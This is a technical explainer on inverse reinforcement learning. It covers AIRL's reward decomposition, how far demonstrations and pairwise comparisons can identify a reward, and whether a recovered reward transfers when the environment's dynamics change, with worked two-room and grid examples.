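In the two-room task, suppose the learner starts by choosing each room half the time, while the expert chooses X 80% of the time. A fully trained discriminator gives X a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 and Y a score of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29, with f equal to log 0.8 for X and log 0.2 for Y. The policy's reward in step 3 is 0.47 for X and −0.92 for Y, so the learner shifts towards X. The next table shows the fully trained discriminator at later stages, including one where the learner chooses X more often than the expert does.

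| Learner's share for X | D for X | D for Y | f(X) − f(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1.386 |
| 65% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 1.386 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.386 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1.386 |

D stops scoring X higher as the learner improves, but f keeps a constant gap of ln 4, the same result as maximum-entropy IRL. The example is easy for AIRL because every run starts in the same state. In a longer task, f also reflects differences in how often the expert and the learner visit each state, and it stabilizes only when these differences disappear.

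Even then, f has a weakness as a reward. At the optimum it equals log π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is the reward that merely restates the old policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the actual reward. The other two terms are *potential shaping*, which adds the discounted change in a function of the state and leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

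A robot in a corridor, two steps from its charger, illustrates what g and h do. Only the charger gives a reward, of 1, and γ is 0.9. Ignoring the bonus for varied behaviour, the values of the three positions are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If h equals these values, a step forward from the far end scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while standing still scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.08. So f penalises standing still, although neither move earns a reward, because h is higher nearer the charger. If someone blocked the corridor, h would be out of date, but g would still be 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant when actions have predictable results and the true reward depends only on the state. They base their claim that g transfers to new dynamics on this result.

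AIRL imitates demonstrations about as well as GAIL when g may depend on the action as well as the state. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,239 on a simulated four-legged "ant", compared with GAIL's 1,359, and 1,840 on a running "half-cheetah", compared with GAIL's 1,643. Restricting g to the state, as the proof requires, reduced AIRL's half-cheetah score to 892, so a reward designed for reuse can work less well on the original task.

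### A score fitted to recent behaviour

In the last row of the table, the discriminator scores Y higher than X, even though the expert usually avoids Y. This score is useful for training because a learner that goes to X 95% of the time should go to Y more often to match the expert, but it doesn't mean that Y is the better room. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023) explains that a discriminator's scores indicate how the current policy should change, and can't be used to judge a path independently of that policy.

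Behaviour that neither the expert nor the current learner shows is a bigger problem. Suppose the building has a third room, which the learner tried early in training and then abandoned. Both frequencies are now zero, so the formula for the best discriminator gives 0/0, and any score for that room fits the current data equally well. The score the network outputs there depends on its initial weights, what remains of earlier training and how similar the third room looks to the other two. AIRL's f has the same problem, since it learns from the same data. This need not hurt the trained policy, which stays near the demonstrations, but an agent trained from scratch on the frozen score will begin in such places.

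Keeping old behaviour in the training data should help. Guided cost learning does this, and *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *OPIRL* (2021) train on a store of past steps, though *OPIRL* does so mainly to reduce the number of new trials needed. The stored data still covers only what earlier versions of the learner did.

Because the score changes with the learner, combining demonstrations with preferences is also awkward. A person's preference between two runs doesn't depend on the learner's current behaviour, so a preference model needs a fixed reward. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* reports that adding a preference objective to an adversarial one without further changes performs poorly. The paper instead adds the logarithm of the current policy's probability back to the discriminator's estimate, which cancels the dependence on the learner.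 With a perfect discriminator, the result is again log π_E(a | s). This puts preferences and demonstrations on a common scale, but it still doesn't separate the expert's aim from its habits.

### Dropping the adversarial game

In adversarial training, each network keeps changing the data or the target that the other learns from, which can make training unstable. Every round also needs new trials. Some newer methods therefore fix the reward before training the policy, so that the policy's target doesn't change. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes one of them, coherent soft imitation learning, which first clones the expert and then computes a reward by comparing the clone with a reference policy. In the two-room task, with a clone that goes to X 80% of the time and a reference that picks at random, the logarithm of the ratio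 is 0.47 for X and −0.92 for Y. These are the same rewards as in AIRL's first round, but computed without a discriminator. In states that nobody demonstrated, however, the reward is only as accurate as the clone's guess.

The same paper proposes PIRO, which keeps learning the reward but limits how far it can move in each update, much as guided cost learning limits the policy. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) aim to infer an opponent's goals while the opponent is still acting, without waiting for a large batch of recordings. Their method revises the reward as observations arrive, using the curvature of the objective as well as its slope to take better steps. They report that it recovers the rewards of expert agents in standard and adversarial benchmarks. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score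 Matching* (2026) attempts to remove the loop between reward and policy.

Offline IRL reduces trials the most, because the learner works only from existing recordings. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is an early example. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) addresses settings that involve people, where trial and error can do harm, and lists heavy computation as a drawback of AIRL. Because an offline learner can't practice in the environment, it has to rely on a model of the dynamics or on cautious assumptions about actions missing from the data.

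### A reward for every road

The Google Maps project, which Rawat and Rust still believed in 2026 to be the largest published application of IRL, also avoids the adversarial game. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road network with 200 million states and a training run that used 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over a large cluster. Because the dynamics of a road network are known, the developers could still solve the forward problem and reduce the computation it required. They trained a separate reward for each region of the world. Their algorithm weighs all possible continuations for the first ten road segments, as maximum-entropy IRL does, and then assumes that the driver takes the single best route. Training was 70% faster than with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, and the routes were slightly better.

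Google had a practical reason to learn a reward rather than a policy. Every destination is a new task, so a policy would need separate values for each one, while the same road rewards work for all of them. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and use a standard route-finding program to find the route for each request. This is the reusability that Ng and Russell had in mind, although here the destination changes, not the dynamics.

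Worldwide, about 50% of driving routes exactly matched the traveller's own, up from about 43% with a baseline of travel time plus hand-tuned penalties. That is a relative improvement of 16%, compared with 24% for mopeds and scooters in the regions where the developers had data. The gains over the next-best IRL method were only 0.4% and 0.2%, so the choice of algorithm made little difference.

The form of the reward mattered much more. In nine test cities, ordinary maximum-entropy IRL matched 45.2% of driving routes with a linear reward and 45.4% with a neural network. Giving every road segment its own adjustable reward raised this to 49.2%, and combining these rewards with the neural network raised it to 50.1%. Most of the 360 million parameters are these individual rewards. In Nottingham, one of them corrected a map error. The data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never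 closed, but the model learned from drivers' behaviour to use the road. Such a correction is valuable, but it doesn't transfer to other mislabelled roads. The regional models also did worse outside their own regions, so much of what they learned was local.

IRL succeeded here with known dynamics, a huge number of demonstrations, and test trips on the same roads as the training trips. A robot learning from 30 demonstrations has none of these advantages.

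## How much of the reward do demonstrations and comparisons determine?

Increasing a robot's demonstrations from 30 to 3,000 would probably improve the reward it learns. But different rewards can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and these can't be told apart with any number of demonstrations. This limit comes from the data, so it applies to every algorithm, from Ng and Russell's linear programme to AIRL. Researchers study it as *identifiability*, which is how far perfect, unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward.

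*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of the reward can be determined from demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of data. It treats each kind of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns what the learner would observe. For demonstrations, f returns the behaviour of an expert with that reward. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the learner cannot use that kind of data to tell R₁ from R₂.

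This may not matter. Let g be whatever the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy for a task. The data are good enough if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. Skalse and Abate point out that recovering the expert's actual reward is unnecessary if the goal is only to imitate the expert, but crucial if the goal is to learn what the expert wants.

### Changes that demonstrations can't detect

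The most familiar undetectable change is adding a constant to the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, or always lasts the same number of steps, every policy gains the same amount, so the expert has no reason to act differently.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the behaviour of a strictly optimal expert, because the best action stays the best. Such an expert leaves much more than the scale undetermined. Its behaviour shows which actions are best in each state but not by how much, so their advantage over the other actions could be any positive amount and could differ from state to state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, conclude that very little can be said about the reward in this case. A noisy expert is more informative because the frequency of its mistakes reveals the scale of the reward, provided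 the learner knows the temperature (how random the expert's choices are).

Potential shaping is harder to spot. It replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ can be any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. Shaping works like a loan that the agent receives on entering a state and repays on leaving it. The factor γ makes the loan smaller by exactly as much as one step of discounting shrinks the repayment, so the two cancel. Over a whole run, only the repayment for the starting state s₀ is left, and every run from that state loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Adding a constant in an endless task is a special case: with γ = 0.9, a potential of −100 everywhere adds 10 to every step.

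Rewards are also ambiguous when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a van driver takes the motorway, where traffic makes half of all trips late. One reward gives 2 for arriving, late or not. Another gives 4 for arriving on time and nothing for arriving late. Both average 2, so the driver would take the motorway equally often under either, but would care about being late only under the second. A reward of 100 for arriving on time and −96 for arriving late would fit the driver's choices just as well. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution, since it moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average.

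Finally, demonstrations contain no information about the rewards of states that the expert can't reach. They contain almost none about states that a strictly optimal expert could reach but avoids, because those rewards can take almost any values that keep the moves leading there unattractive. A noisy expert would eventually try every option, but it can take a long time to try the bad ones. At a temperature of 1, an expert with two options picks one that is worse by 10 units of reward about once in 22,000 choices. With a few hundred demonstrations, the rewards of rarely visited states are therefore almost as uncertain as those of unreachable ones.

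Bayesian and maximum causal entropy IRL assume noisy experts. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations from such experts determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution and changes in unreachable states. None of these changes affects which policy is optimal in a fixed environment, so a learner that only needs a good policy for the demonstrated task can ignore the ambiguity.

### Two explanations of the same choices

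In the two-room task, the expert goes to X in 80% of its runs, and maximum-entropy IRL infers that a run through X is worth 1.386 more than a run through Y. The data don't determine where in the run the expert receives the extra 1.386. Reward A gives 1.386 in room X and nothing anywhere else, while reward B gives 1.386 for taking action a at the start and nothing in either room. If actions a and b mean using a left-hand and a right-hand door, an expert with reward A wants to be in X, whereas an expert with reward B likes using the left-hand door and doesn't care which room it leads to.

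Without discounting (γ = 1), shaping turns A into B if Φ(X) = 1.386 and Φ is zero at the start, in Y and at the end.

- Going from the start into X used to pay 0. It now pays 0 + 1.386 − 0 = 1.386.
- Staying in X until the run ends used to pay 1.386. It now pays 1.386 + 0 − 1.386 = 0.
- The steps through Y still pay nothing.

Under both rewards, a run through X is worth 1.386 and a run through Y is worth 0, so both predict an 80% share for X.

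Shaping attaches the 1.386 to the move from the start into X, whichever door the expert uses, while B attaches it to the left-hand door. The two versions agree on every possible run in this building, because the left-hand door always leads to X and the right-hand door never does, but the difference will matter later.

Cao and colleagues show how many explanations like these exist. They assume an expert with a known temperature λ, a known discount factor and known dynamics. Every reward that fits the policy π then has the form

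R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) after action a in state s)

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v(s) is then the value that an expert with this reward would assign to state s, counting the bonus for varied behaviour.

An expert's choice depends on the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and behaviour shows only how these sums compare across actions. This leaves one number per state undetermined. For example, a task with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 rewards. The policy provides three independent numbers per state, since the four probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves 100 numbers free.

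In the two-room task, v can take any values at the start, in X and in Y. The table shows four choices, rounded to two decimals.

| Explanation | v at start, in X, in Y | Pay for a | Pay for b | Pay in X | Pay in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A: likes room X | 1.61, 1.39, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Reward B: likes the left-hand door | 1.61, 0, 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restates the old policy | 0, 0, 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
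| Hates room X, loves the left-hand door | 1.61, −5, 0 | 6.39 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

In every row, a run through X is worth 1.39 more than a run through Y. The third row is the reward that AIRL's f reaches when training succeeds. The last row fits the 100 recorded runs perfectly. It is an absurd account of most experts, but we know that from common sense about people and doors.

When several rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, a learner can always choose one by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one by a least-squares rule and proves how accurately a finite amount of data can recover it. With more data, different learners using this rule will converge on the same reward, but the expert may have a different one.

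### When one environment is enough

Some kinds of background knowledge reduce the ambiguity. Knowing that only states carry reward, for example, rules out B and the last two rows of the table, because they assign the two doors different rewards. AIRL makes this assumption when it restricts its reward network g to the state. In the two-room task, the assumption is enough to establish that X is worth 1.386 more than Y. But if the assumption is false and the expert has reward B, the learner will wrongly attribute the preference to the room.

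A deadline can provide evidence that separates the immediate reward from the value of what follows, if we observe the same choice with different amounts of time left. Suppose the expert may also wait at the start, has a fixed number of moves, and needs one move inside a room to collect the room's reward. When only one move remains, an expert with reward A can't collect anything in X, so it has no reason to prefer X and will choose the two doors equally often. An expert with reward B will still choose the left door four times as often as the right one.

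Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem, extending earlier work by Kim and colleagues on deterministic environments, where each action has a predictable result. If the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth, the expert's behaviour until the deadline can determine the reward except for an added constant. For this to work, there must be some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state, and the available action sequences must differ enough in how much time the agent spends in each state. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, and that the run lasts at least d + 1 moves.

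The original two-room task fails these conditions because the expert passes through the start only once, always with the same time left. Many real tasks have no fixed deadline. Even where the conditions hold, the learner needs many runs to estimate how the policy changes with the time remaining. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in these estimates can become large errors in the reward. They also prove that observing the expert in a second, sufficiently different environment, or under a different discount factor, can determine the reward up to a constant.

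### What a comparison can ask about

Comparisons might seem to be a fundamentally different kind of evidence, but the mathematics is almost the same. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bring maximum-entropy IRL and preference learning under one model of choice, the Plackett–Luce model. A person who chooses from K options picks option i with probability

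exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K))

With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, and with every possible path as an option it is Ziebart and colleagues' formula for tasks without randomness. In both cases, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the probabilities, so Zhu and colleagues require the reward's weights to add up to zero. They also use the link between comparisons and maximum-entropy IRL to derive what they describe as the first bound on how much data maximum-entropy IRL needs.

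So the form of the answer gives comparisons no advantage, since choosing the best of a hundred routes is, if anything, more informative than choosing the better of two. Any advantage has to come from the questions, and the two-room task shows which questions help. Suppose that a person judges two pieces of behaviour by the total reward in each, with the usual logistic noise.

| Question | If the person has reward A | If the person has reward B |
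|---|---|---|
| Full runs: through the left-hand door to X, or through the right-hand door to Y? | 80% choose X | 80% choose X |
| Fragments that begin in the rooms: X to the end, or Y to the end? | 80% choose X | 50% choose X |
| Imagined runs with the rooms swapped: through the right-hand door to X, or through the left-hand door to Y? | 80% choose X | 20% choose X |

Comparing the two full runs provides no information beyond the demonstrations. Comparing fragments distinguishes A from B because a fragment that begins in X leaves out the door. Imagining the rooms swapped also distinguishes them, because the left-hand door no longer leads to X.

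Skalse and colleagues prove general versions of the first two rows. Noisy comparisons of complete runs can't rule out potential shaping if the potential is the same in every starting state, nor can they rule out changes to the reward in unreachable states. Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible step. This includes the constant, because the person can compare one step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens. If someone would choose a step over nothing 80% of the time, the step's reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The theorems cover only runs that the actual environment allows, so they don't apply to the swapped rooms.

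When outcomes depend partly on chance, even comparisons of complete runs can reveal more than demonstrations. The van driver can choose the motorway but not the traffic, so the driver's behaviour can't show a dislike of being late. A comparison between a punctual trip and a late one can show it directly. Someone who gets a reward of 4 for punctuality will choose the punctual trip 98% of the time, while someone who gets 2 either way will choose it 50% of the time.

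The expert never faces these useful questions while doing the task. For example, a driver doesn't decide whether there will be a traffic jam, and a visitor doesn't start a run already inside room X. A demonstration could answer some of these questions if an experimenter staged them, for instance by putting the expert in a corridor between the two rooms or by swapping the rooms. But that requires building a new environment, while a comparison may need only a video clip or a description.

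For language models, this advantage mostly disappears in theory. Raters usually compare complete answers to the same prompt, which are full runs from the same start, and the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state. If people wrote each possible answer with a probability proportional to exp(reward), unlimited demonstrations and unlimited comparisons would each determine only the difference in total reward between any two answers to the same prompt. Neither would show which words in an answer earned the reward, or how rewards for one prompt relate to rewards for another.

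In practice, people don't write answers with those probabilities, and any collection of demonstrations will lack almost every possible answer. But a rater can judge a bad answer as soon as a model produces it. For text, then, the argument for comparisons depends on which answers the data cover and how well each model of human choice fits. Theorems that assume unlimited data don't account for coverage.

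### How people judge a fragment

The fragment test works only if people judge a fragment by the reward inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that they do. One of their examples has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash badly into the wall, but the clip ends before the impact. In the second, a car escapes such a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

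Knox and colleagues propose that people judge decisions instead, by their *regret*:

regret = sum over the steps of (value of acting optimally from this state) − (value of taking this action and then acting optimally)

A fragment in which every action is optimal has zero regret, even if it starts in a terrible situation. The probability of preferring one fragment to another is again logistic, but depends on the difference in regret. For runs that start in the same state, have predictable results and end the task, the regret model makes the same predictions as the model that adds up rewards.

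Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret, noisy or not, identify a reward with the right set of optimal policies. This is weaker than recovering the reward of every step. Rewards A and B have the same optimal policy, so a learner may return either and still satisfy the theorem.

Regret removes the advantage of fragments in the two-room task. There is only one thing to do inside X and only one inside Y, so both fragments have zero regret under both rewards, and people with either reward would split 50–50. Comparing the first steps doesn't help either. Choosing the right-hand door has a regret of 1.386 under both rewards, so both groups would prefer the left-hand door 80% of the time. More generally, Skalse and colleagues show that shaping and redistribution don't change the quantity that makes up regret. Preferences based on regret therefore fail to distinguish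 the same rewards that a noisy expert's demonstrations fail to distinguish. The swapped rooms still separate A from B, provided that the person judges each decision by its results in the imagined building.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by collecting preferences from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers judged a delivery game on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a small amount that depended on the road surface. Regret predicted their preferences better than the sum of rewards did, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to policies that fitted human preferences better. The evidence comes from one simple game where good and bad moves are easy to recognise, but it makes the strong result about fragments look fragile, because that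 result holds only if people ignore what a fragment leads to. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and interface design can push people towards either way of judging. If so, the instructions to raters partly determine what their answers can identify.

### What comparisons leave open

Even when people judge fragments by the sum of their rewards, their comparisons can fail to determine the reward in ways that matter. If the two fragments always have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and doesn't change any answer. This is harmless when all runs are equally long, but not when the agent can end the task. If a maze gives a reward of −1 per step until the exit, adding 2 makes every step worth +1, and the best policy is then to stay in the maze forever. Knox and colleagues found that the usual preference model performed catastrophically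 in grid tasks of this kind unless they added a special fix. This is consistent with the theorem about fragments, which also allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths.

An expert who walks straight to the exit provides strong evidence against a reward of +1 per step. Demonstrations of complete runs can therefore help determine the constant added to every step's reward, which comparisons of equal-length fragments leave open, while the comparisons show where the reward lies. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data always reduces the ambiguity when each separates some rewards that the other can't. They add that most kinds of data are ambiguous in similar ways as long as the environment stays the same, so such combinations may be uncommon.

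Perfectly consistent comparisons can also leave the reward undetermined, because they give only the order of the outcomes. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that pays either 11 or −10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe option would be better. In both cases, someone who always prefers the outcome with more reward will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so even unlimited comparisons of these outcomes cannot show whether to gamble.

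Logistic noise solves this problem in principle, because the proportion of contrary answers shows how far apart two outcomes are. In practice, the difference between those proportions can be tiny. With a prize of 11, about one answer in 60,000 would favour the safe outcome over the win, and with a prize of 9, about one in 8,100. Asking about the gamble itself would be more practical and wouldn't rely on noise. According to Skalse and colleagues, preferences between whole distributions of runs determine the reward up to scale, the same limited shaping and changes in unreachable states.

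Comparisons may also fail to determine the discount factor, γ. Knox and colleagues note that well-known applications to language models treat a whole answer as a single step. The reward of a single step doesn't depend on γ, so the comparisons contain no information about how much later rewards should count. This doesn't matter for a one-off answer, because nothing follows it. In a long conversation, a developer would have to choose how much to favor a better result later over a pleasing reply now, and one-step comparisons couldn't inform that choice.

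All these results assume that people have compared every relevant pair, usually many times. Zhu and colleagues drop that assumption for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The error in the fitted weights shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. But this guarantee covers error only along the differences between the compared options. If the two answers in every pair were equally long, the weight on length could be anything. Zhu and colleagues construct a task with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible reward on average, however many comparisons the learner collects. Given the same comparisons, a policy that discounts rarely compared actions gets steadily closer to the best possible reward as their number grows.

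## Does a recovered reward work in a changed environment?

Suppose someone swaps the two corridors in the two-room building, so that the left-hand door now leads to room Y and the right-hand door to room X. Rewards A and B explained the expert's behaviour in the old building equally well, but they lead to different behaviour in the new one. An agent trained on A is rewarded for being in room X, so it switches to the right-hand door and still reaches X in 80% of its runs. An agent trained on B is rewarded for choosing the left-hand door, so it still takes action a 80% of the time and usually ends up in Y.

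If the expert wanted to be in X, each run that reaches X has a reward of 1.386. The agent trained on reward A then earns an average of 0.8 × 1.386 = 1.11 per run, and the agent trained on reward B earns 0.28. An untrained agent that picks a door at random would earn 0.69, more than the agent trained on B. The table also includes the other rewards that fitted the original demonstrations.

| Learned reward | Runs that reach X after the swap | True reward earned |
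|---|---|---|
| A: 1.39 for being in X | 80% | 1.11 |
| 1.39 for moving from the start into X, by either door | 80% | 1.11 |
| None (random choice) | 50% | 0.69 |
| B: 1.39 for using the left-hand door | 20% | 0.28 |
| Restates the old policy | 20% | 0.28 |
| Hates room X, loves the left-hand door | 0.001% | 0.00 |

The second row is reward A after potential shaping. It transfers perfectly because its bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches. B gives the same bonus for the action that led to that state under the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues attribute failed transfer to learners representing a shaped reward in terms of actions, which makes the old dynamics part of the reward.

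If the expert really did like the left-hand door, B would be the better reward, because optimizing it would yield 1.11 after the swap and optimizing A only 0.28.

### Restricting the reward to states

Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. If the expert wants to be in X, reward A is disentangled with respect to both versions of the building, but reward B isn't. A reward that depends only on the state can't favor the use of a particular door, so AIRL restricts its reward network g to the state.

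The theorem behind this restriction says that a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, provided that

- the true reward depends only on the state,
- the learned reward does too, and makes the expert's policy optimal in the training environment, and
- the training environment is *decomposable*.

An environment is decomposable if chains of linked states connect every state to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them from the same state in one step. In the two-room building, X and Y are linked because the agent can reach either from the start.

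The proof shows why the links matter. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by hidden shaping with a potential f. In state s the difference is

γ × (average f of the next state) − f(s)

and it has to be the same for every action, because neither reward depends on the action. If actions have predictable results, all the states one step away from s must therefore have the same f. Following the links from state to state makes f the same everywhere, which leaves only a constant between the two rewards.

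A counter that must move one square at a time on a chessboard, never diagonally, shows what happens without the links. Every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no link joins the two colours. In an endless task, a bonus on every white square adds the same amount to every run from a given start, so the expert's behaviour can't rule it out. In a new environment where the counter may stand still, an agent that inherits this bonus could stay on a white square just to collect it. Fu and colleagues mention the option of staying put as one way to make a training environment decomposable. On the chessboard, that option would link the two colours, and the expert's behaviour could then rule out the bonus.

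They tested the restriction to state-only rewards in three settings. The simplest had 16 states, 4 actions and random dynamics, with a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it under new random dynamics behaved optimally. When the reward could also depend on the action, the agent did only slightly better than one acting at random.

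The second task was a small maze where the agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. The way round was on the left in training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Action-dependent rewards led the agent along its old route, which was now blocked. A GAIL policy transferred without changes scored −29.9 (higher is better). The adversarial version of guided cost learning scored −40.2 with an action-dependent reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

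The third test changed the agent's body. AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward made the ant face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, which it never did in the demonstrations. This policy scored 130.3 on average over five runs, while GAIL's old policy scored −58.8 and guided cost learning scored about −44 with either kind of reward.

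The comparisons with GAIL and guided cost learning are weaker than they look, because GAIL's policy got no practice with the damaged body and guided cost learning had performed poorly even without transfer. The most informative control is AIRL with an action-dependent reward, which used the same algorithm and had the same chance to practise, but also failed to get the ant moving forwards. So restricting the reward to states clearly helped. However, a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and the policy trained on the recovered state-only reward scored only about 41% of that.

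### Is the restriction enough?

Researchers who used AIRL after Fu and colleagues sometimes got poor transfer, and some of them blamed the theorem. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call decomposability overly restrictive and hard to verify, and propose a different condition. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, and I the identity matrix. The rank of P − I is the number of its singular values that aren't zero, where a zero marks a direction that the matrix wipes out. One direction always disappears, because each row of P adds up to 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for a discount factor close to 1, a state-only reward is determined up to a constant exactly when no other direction disappears:

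rank(P − I) = (number of states) − 1

P is usually unknown, so they ask how often a random P meets this condition. They draw each row from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. They prove that as the number of states grows, exactly one singular value is zero and the rest are close to 1, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. They conclude that the condition holds almost automatically in large environments, so something else must cause poor transfer.

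This argument depends heavily on how P is drawn. If its rows are random, the agent can jump from any state to any other in one step, whereas a robot in a maze can reach only neighbouring squares. Zhang and colleagues allow for some obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values move away from 1 as the obstacles get wider.

A more basic problem is that P averages over the expert's actions, but the expert reveals its reward only by choosing between them. An example is an environment that *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses for another purpose. It has two states, and the next state is state 0 with a probability of 75% whatever the agent does. The rank of P − I is 1, as the condition requires for two states, and the two states are also linked in Fu and colleagues' sense. But the expert's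 actions don't affect the next state, so its behaviour fits every state-only reward equally well, including the true reward with its sign reversed. When outcomes depend on chance, neither condition is enough by itself, because the expert also has to be able to influence how often it visits each state.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more persuasive than their theorem. They tested three transfers between mazes with different walls, one to the ant with disabled legs, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. For each, they varied the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL and the one used to train the new policy. The best combination used PPO, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, to recover the reward, and then SAC, which reuses old experience, to train on it in the new environment. In all five cases, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as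 one trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC inside AIRL transferred badly. Zhang and colleagues argue that reusing old experience makes the updates noisier, and that AIRL needs stable updates to recover a reward. Some reported transfer failures may therefore be due to training problems that better algorithms can fix.

### What one environment can't guarantee

The restriction to states is an assumption about the expert, and demonstrations from one environment can't confirm it. Skalse and Abate prove that, without some such assumption, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly may have different optimal policies from the true reward if the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state. Their result covers every behavioural model in which the expert acts the same after redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. These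 models include the strictly optimal expert and the two standard noisy ones. Skalse and Abate also measure how far apart two rewards are in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1 that tracks the worst loss from optimising one instead of the other. For any expert behaviour, the rewards that fit it include two at the maximum distance of 1 under the new dynamics.

Their example is a grid with slippery squares. An agent that tries to go right lands on the square to the right, the one above it or the one below it, with equal chances, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal square on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both rewards, going right gives 1 on average, going left gives −1, and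 going up or down gives 0, so no demonstration on the slippery grid can distinguish them. Once the grid is dry and the agent moves exactly where it intends, the best move is right under the first reward and left under the second.

Even a tiny change in the dynamics can do the same damage. Suppose an action works 99% of the time and slips 1% of the time, and its true reward is 1 for working and 0 for slipping. A reward of −1 for working and 198 for slipping has the same average, 0.99. In a world without slips, the action is worth 1 under the true reward but −1 under the false one. The smaller the change in the dynamics, the more extreme the false reward has to be, and few people would believe that an expert values slipping at 198. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from a single expert does transfer to small enough changes in the dynamics if the possible rewards are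 bounded and depend only on the state and action. Both results are correct, and they differ because the first lets the learner consider more extreme rewards.

Skalse and Abate prove the same kind of result for the discount factor. Potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor for which it was computed. Their example has a start, an end and an optional stop between them. Suppose the expert has γ = 0.9 and the learned reward includes a potential of −100 at the stop. The agent loses 90 on arriving there and gets 100 one step later, which is worth 90 on arrival, so the two cancel. For an agent with γ = 0.95, the later 100 is worth 95, so stopping gains it 5. A large enough negative potential would outweigh any real reason for going straight to the end. As with the dynamics, the rewards that fit include two at the maximum distance from each other for any new discount factor, unless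 the agent's actions never affect what happens next.

These results concern guarantees, so they don't show that a typical learned reward fails. Skalse and Abate point out that a learner biased toward simple or sparse rewards may do well if true rewards tend to be of that kind.

Comparisons between steps could distinguish the two rewards even while the grid is still slippery. A step straight to the right and a diagonal slide are equally good under the first reward, but the slide is better by 3 under the second. This gives preference reward models a theoretical advantage in changed environments, but only if people judge steps by their rewards and not by regret.

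### Watching the expert in two environments

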